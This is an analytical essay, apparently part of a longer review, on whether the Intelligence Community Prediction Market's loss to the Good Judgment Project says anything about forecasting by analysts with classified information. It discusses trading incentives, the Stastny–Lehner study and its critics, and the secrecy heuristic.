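GJP's formula would also have countered this overstatement, because extremizing lowers probabilities that are below 50 percent. With a coefficient of 2, a pooled forecast of 18 percent becomes about 5 percent, which is lower than the 10 percent the forecasters believed. The scoring rule may have given GJP some advantage, but it is unlikely to account for most of a 35 percent gap.

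## Whether the analysts' market shows what analysts with secret information can do

GJP's win over the ICPM counts as a win over intelligence analysts only if the market fairly represents them. People with security clearances traded on it voluntarily, alongside their regular work, and their trading may not reflect much about how well analysts do that work. Ignatius's remark about secrets depends on the same assumption. If the traders had classified data and still lost, perhaps the data did not help them.

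### Who traded and what they stood to gain

*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) describes the ICPM as open to government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance. The people eligible to trade were a wider group than the "professional analysts" Tetlock spoke of, since many people with a clearance do technical or administrative work, but many of the actual traders were probably analysts.

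Samotin and colleagues report that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the market between its launch in 2010 and 2020, when its funding ended. That averages about 44 forecasts per person. Several hundred people traded regularly, so the typical participant probably made far fewer.

Traders also chose their own questions. In a comment under the review by technicalities and colleagues, Ruhl asked whether an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble. Analysts may have stuck to subjects they knew, or treated the market as a game, a break or a chance to try something new. Ruhl concluded that we don't know whether the ICPM reflected expert opinion at all.

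Traders earned points for accuracy, and probably little else. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, all familiar with the ICPM or ACE, about why the agencies had made so little use of either. Sixty percent mentioned bureaucratic politics, a category that included analysts' lack of professional incentives to use such platforms. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. Analysts had more to gain from spending their time on other work. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, note that some practitioners describe an informal "bean count," in which managers judge analysts by how much they publish.

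### Thin trading on a closed network

On a classified network, a price is more likely to stay wrong for lack of traders, because nearly everyone who might correct it cannot trade there. Ruhl quoted a policy paper he had co-written, which argues that classified markets will always have this problem and need technical remedies such as an automated market maker.

The ICPM's formula changed the price only in response to trades, but the right price can change when nobody is trading. Suppose traders put the chance that a ceasefire will collapse within a hundred days at 30 percent, with the same risk each day. After sixty quiet days, the probability should have fallen to about 13 percent, but if nobody has traded, the price is still 30 percent. If the ceasefire holds, a day at 30 percent scores 0.18 and a day at 13 percent scores 0.03. Because the official comparison used daily scores, each day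 at an outdated price added to the market's error.

Spread evenly over ten years, 190,000 forecasts come to about 52 a day. If, say, a hundred questions were open at once, each would have attracted a trade roughly every other day. That would keep most prices reasonably up to date, but trading is never spread evenly, and obscure questions may have gone weeks without a trade. Poll forecasts can also go stale, but a volunteer in a poll can change an answer without spending points.

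### Whether the market was a fair benchmark

The ICPM may also make analysts look better than they are, because trading was in some ways easier than ordinary intelligence work. David Mandel, a psychologist who studies intelligence analysis, set out the differences in a 2019 commentary. Traders could pick their topics, wait until they had something to say, and revise it later. In ordinary work, managers usually assign the topics and policymakers want answers by a deadline. Traders also learned exactly how accurate they had been. And people who volunteer to put numbers on their beliefs may be better at it than colleagues who don't.

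In 2018, Stastny and Lehner compared the market's forecasts with the agencies' written reports. They took 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014, each reflecting the consensus of analysts from several agencies, and turned passages from them into 99 forecasting questions. In their made-up example, analysts write with "moderate confidence" that a country faces a growing risk of violence, and add that two armed groups might clash. The matching question is whether, before a fixed date, a clash between the groups will kill at least a hundred people within a week.

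The questions then went onto the ICPM. Separately, five experienced analysts gave their own forecasts, read the reports, and estimated what probability each report implied. They then estimated this again in light of later news. No analyst covered every question, and sixteen questions had only one analyst. The researchers compared these answers with the market price on the same day. They measured absolute error, the difference between the probability and what happened, so a forecast of 70 percent has an error of 0.30 if the event occurs.

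| Forecast | Average absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| ICPM price | 0.302 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading the report | 0.371 |
| Report as readers understood it, given later news | 0.394 |
| Report as readers understood it | 0.416 |

The market's forecasts were about 11 percentage points (0.114) closer to the truth than the reports' were. The market's fresher information explains little of this lead. The questions reached the market between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, but the lead was smaller on the questions with the longest delays. Allowing readers of the reports to take later news into account narrowed the gap by only about a fifth.

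Vague writing may explain more. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' interpretations of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points. This ambiguity is a defect in the reports, because a policymaker would face it too, but it is different from poor judgment by their writers.

Traders overestimated how likely events were on these questions, although Stastny and Lehner thought the questions were unusually hard. When the market price was between 60 and 80 percent, the event happened only 4 times out of 15. When it was between 20 and 40 percent, the event happened 4 times out of 35. If traders also overestimated on the questions they shared with GJP, volunteers could have gained an advantage just by remembering that most feared events do not occur.

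Mandel's main objection was that the study had measured the five readers instead of the reports. Each reader wrote down a personal forecast right before estimating, on the same percentage scale, what the report implied, and it would be hard to put the first number out of mind. Across all 258 judgments, the personal forecasts and the readings of the reports had a correlation of 0.52. When Mandel averaged each reader's Brier scores, the correlation between the two kinds of forecast was 0.98, meaning that readers who forecast well also made the reports look accurate.

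The readers' skill seemed to vary a great deal. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 on the halved version of the scale, where answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. With five other readers, the reports could have looked much better or much worse. Some of this spread may have come from the questions, since the readers did not all answer the same ones. A reader with a hard set would have scored badly both as a forecaster and as an interpreter.

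In their reply, Lehner and Stastny argued that readers' interpretations of the reports would correlate with their personal forecasts even without any bias, because both are forecasts of the same events. They gave the example of someone who predicts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies down a website's predictions. The two lists will agree closely, since both have warm summers and cold winters, even though the copying is accurate. To allow for this, they compared each reader's interpretations with other readers' personal forecasts. That correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.43 when both numbers came from the same reader. By their rough estimate, readers' own opinions accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in how they interpreted the reports.

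They also rejected the idea that a report contains one correct probability for readers to recover. An author who writes "fair chance" may mean nothing more exact, and the study measured how accurate the reports were as readers understood them. This is a good defence of the finding that the market beat the reports by that measure, but it does not show that the market's traders forecast better than the reports' authors.

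Mandel also pointed out that the Brier scores of the readers' personal forecasts did not differ significantly from the market's, and that the forecasts they updated after reading the reports were marginally more accurate than the market. The table shows that the market was more accurate by absolute error, so the result depends partly on the measure. But if a handful of experienced analysts working alone could roughly match the ICPM, its score was not the best that analysts could do.

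Canadian forecasts also give reason to doubt that the ICPM result applies to intelligence analysts in general. Mandel and Alan Barnes had scored numerical forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, and most of those forecasts looked less than six months ahead. Members of GJP later wrote that their best teams had achieved similar Brier scores over similar periods. The Canadian analysts answered different questions, which may have been easier, so the similar scores don't show that the two groups were equally good at forecasting.

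A forecasting market also leaves out much of what analysts do. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that many intelligence estimates concern the present or the past, such as the 2007 judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme. Published estimates also go through a long review, which may make them more or less accurate than individual analysts' opinions. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that results from forecasting competitions "do not directly translate into inferences about estimative accuracy" across the intelligence community.

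### The secrecy heuristic

Ignatius's source could be right that classified access does not necessarily improve forecasts, because people may trust information more when it is secret. Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd named this tendency in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014). According to Oliver's comments under Arb's review, Goldstein and colleagues offered it as one possible explanation for GJP's lead. Ruhl thought comparisons of this kind might reveal more about the heuristic than about forecasters' ability.

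Travers and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, people who had to make recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information. In the second, people rated documents attributed to the State Department and the National Security Council as better when the documents were secret. The third repeated this with a National Security Council document, and people also thought better of others' decisions when those decisions relied on secret information.

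One of the experiments used two real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. Van Boven and Judd described the papers in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* in The New York Times. The government had already released both papers, so the researchers could change the label without changing the text. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) gives average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, on a scale from 1 to 11.

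That is a difference of about half a point. It shows that the label affects how people rate documents and decisions, but the experiments didn't measure how accurately people forecast. Richey, writing on a blog about intelligence analysis, thought the heuristic probably affects professionals too. They might be more prone to it because their employers prize secrets, or less prone because they see many secret reports turn out to be wrong. A short paper from the National Intelligence University (2021), which educates US intelligence staff, describes a strong preference inside the agencies for classified over open sources, "at times to the detriment of accuracy."

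Overrating a secret can do more harm than never having seen it. Suppose public evidence gives an event a 20 percent chance, and a secret report then arrives that is twice as likely to turn up if the event is coming as if it is not. The report should raise the probability to 33 percent. An analyst who treats it as three times as strong as it is will say 60 percent. If such events happen a third of the time, the three possible answers have these average Brier scores:

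| Use of the secret report | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs it correctly | 33 percent | 0.44 |
| Never sees it | 20 percent | 0.48 |
| Overrates it | 60 percent | 0.59 |

In this example the secret is useful, but the analyst who trusts it too much does worse than an outsider who reads only the newspapers. That error is much larger than any the experiments demonstrated. Still, the example shows why a poor result for people with classified data would not prove that the data were useless.

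### Why the comparison cannot settle the value of secrets

To find out whether classified data improved the ICPM's forecasts, researchers would have to compare the same analysts, or randomly chosen groups of them, with and without access to it. Neither the market nor the tournament included this comparison. GJP's volunteers and the ICPM's traders also differed in their training, their pay and the way their forecasts were combined.

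The closest thing to a test is the comparison between the ICPM and GJP's own market, whose traders had no official access to secrets. The two markets were nearly tied, so classified data probably didn't give the ICPM's traders an overwhelming advantage. It could still have given them a moderate one that was cancelled out by weaker incentives or less training.

What the market shows also depends on how many of the questions secret information could help to answer. IARPA put its questions to thousands of members of the public, so it had to choose events whose outcomes would become public. Intercepts may be far more useful for forecasting a military attack than an oil price. Ciocca and colleagues list the accurate prediction of Russia's invasion of Ukraine among the intelligence community's public successes, and secret evidence of preparations could be decisive for a question like that.

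If classified data were relevant to 14 of the 139 shared questions and halved the market's score on those, the market's overall score would improve by only 5 percent, assuming all the questions were equally hard. That improvement would be easy to miss beside a gap of nearly 35 percent. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened without scores for each question and some record of what secret reporting existed on it. Having a clearance also did not mean that a trader had seen the relevant reports. Agencies restrict many secrets to the people who need them for their work, so a trader forecasting outside a speciality may have known only what was in the news.

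Better tests are possible. Mandel proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working by conventional methods, then varying one feature at a time, such as whether the analysts state their probabilities in words or numbers. Ciocca and colleagues recommended that the government run both a classified and an unclassified forecasting platform. If the government put the same questions on both and assigned analysts to them at random, it could learn much more about the effect of secret information than it can from the ICPM. The questions would have to cover subjects on which the analysts had not yet seen classified reports, because they cannot forget what they have already read.

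### Generalists and specialists in AI forecasting

People have also used the 30 percent figure to suggest that good generalist forecasters deserve more trust than specialists, including on the future of artificial intelligence. Kokotajlo quoted Tetlock's "25 or 30 percent" in a 2019 post for AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, as part of the evidence on how to forecast well. Kokotajlo warned in the same post that the tournament's questions were mostly about geopolitics and looked a few years ahead at most, so they did not directly show how predictable AI is, but still thought the forecasters' habits would carry over, because people who were accurate on one kind of geopolitical question tended to be accurate on others. In 2022, technicalities and colleagues were more doubtful. They suggested that expertise might matter more in machine learning, since predicting what larger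 models will be able to do takes some understanding of how they work, and that it might be better to recruit machine-learning specialists who enjoy forecasting. They put only 40 percent confidence in this. The ICPM result does little to settle the disagreement, because its traders were not necessarily specialists in what they were forecasting. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, replying to the review, said the best results come from combining superforecasters and experts rather than choosing between them.
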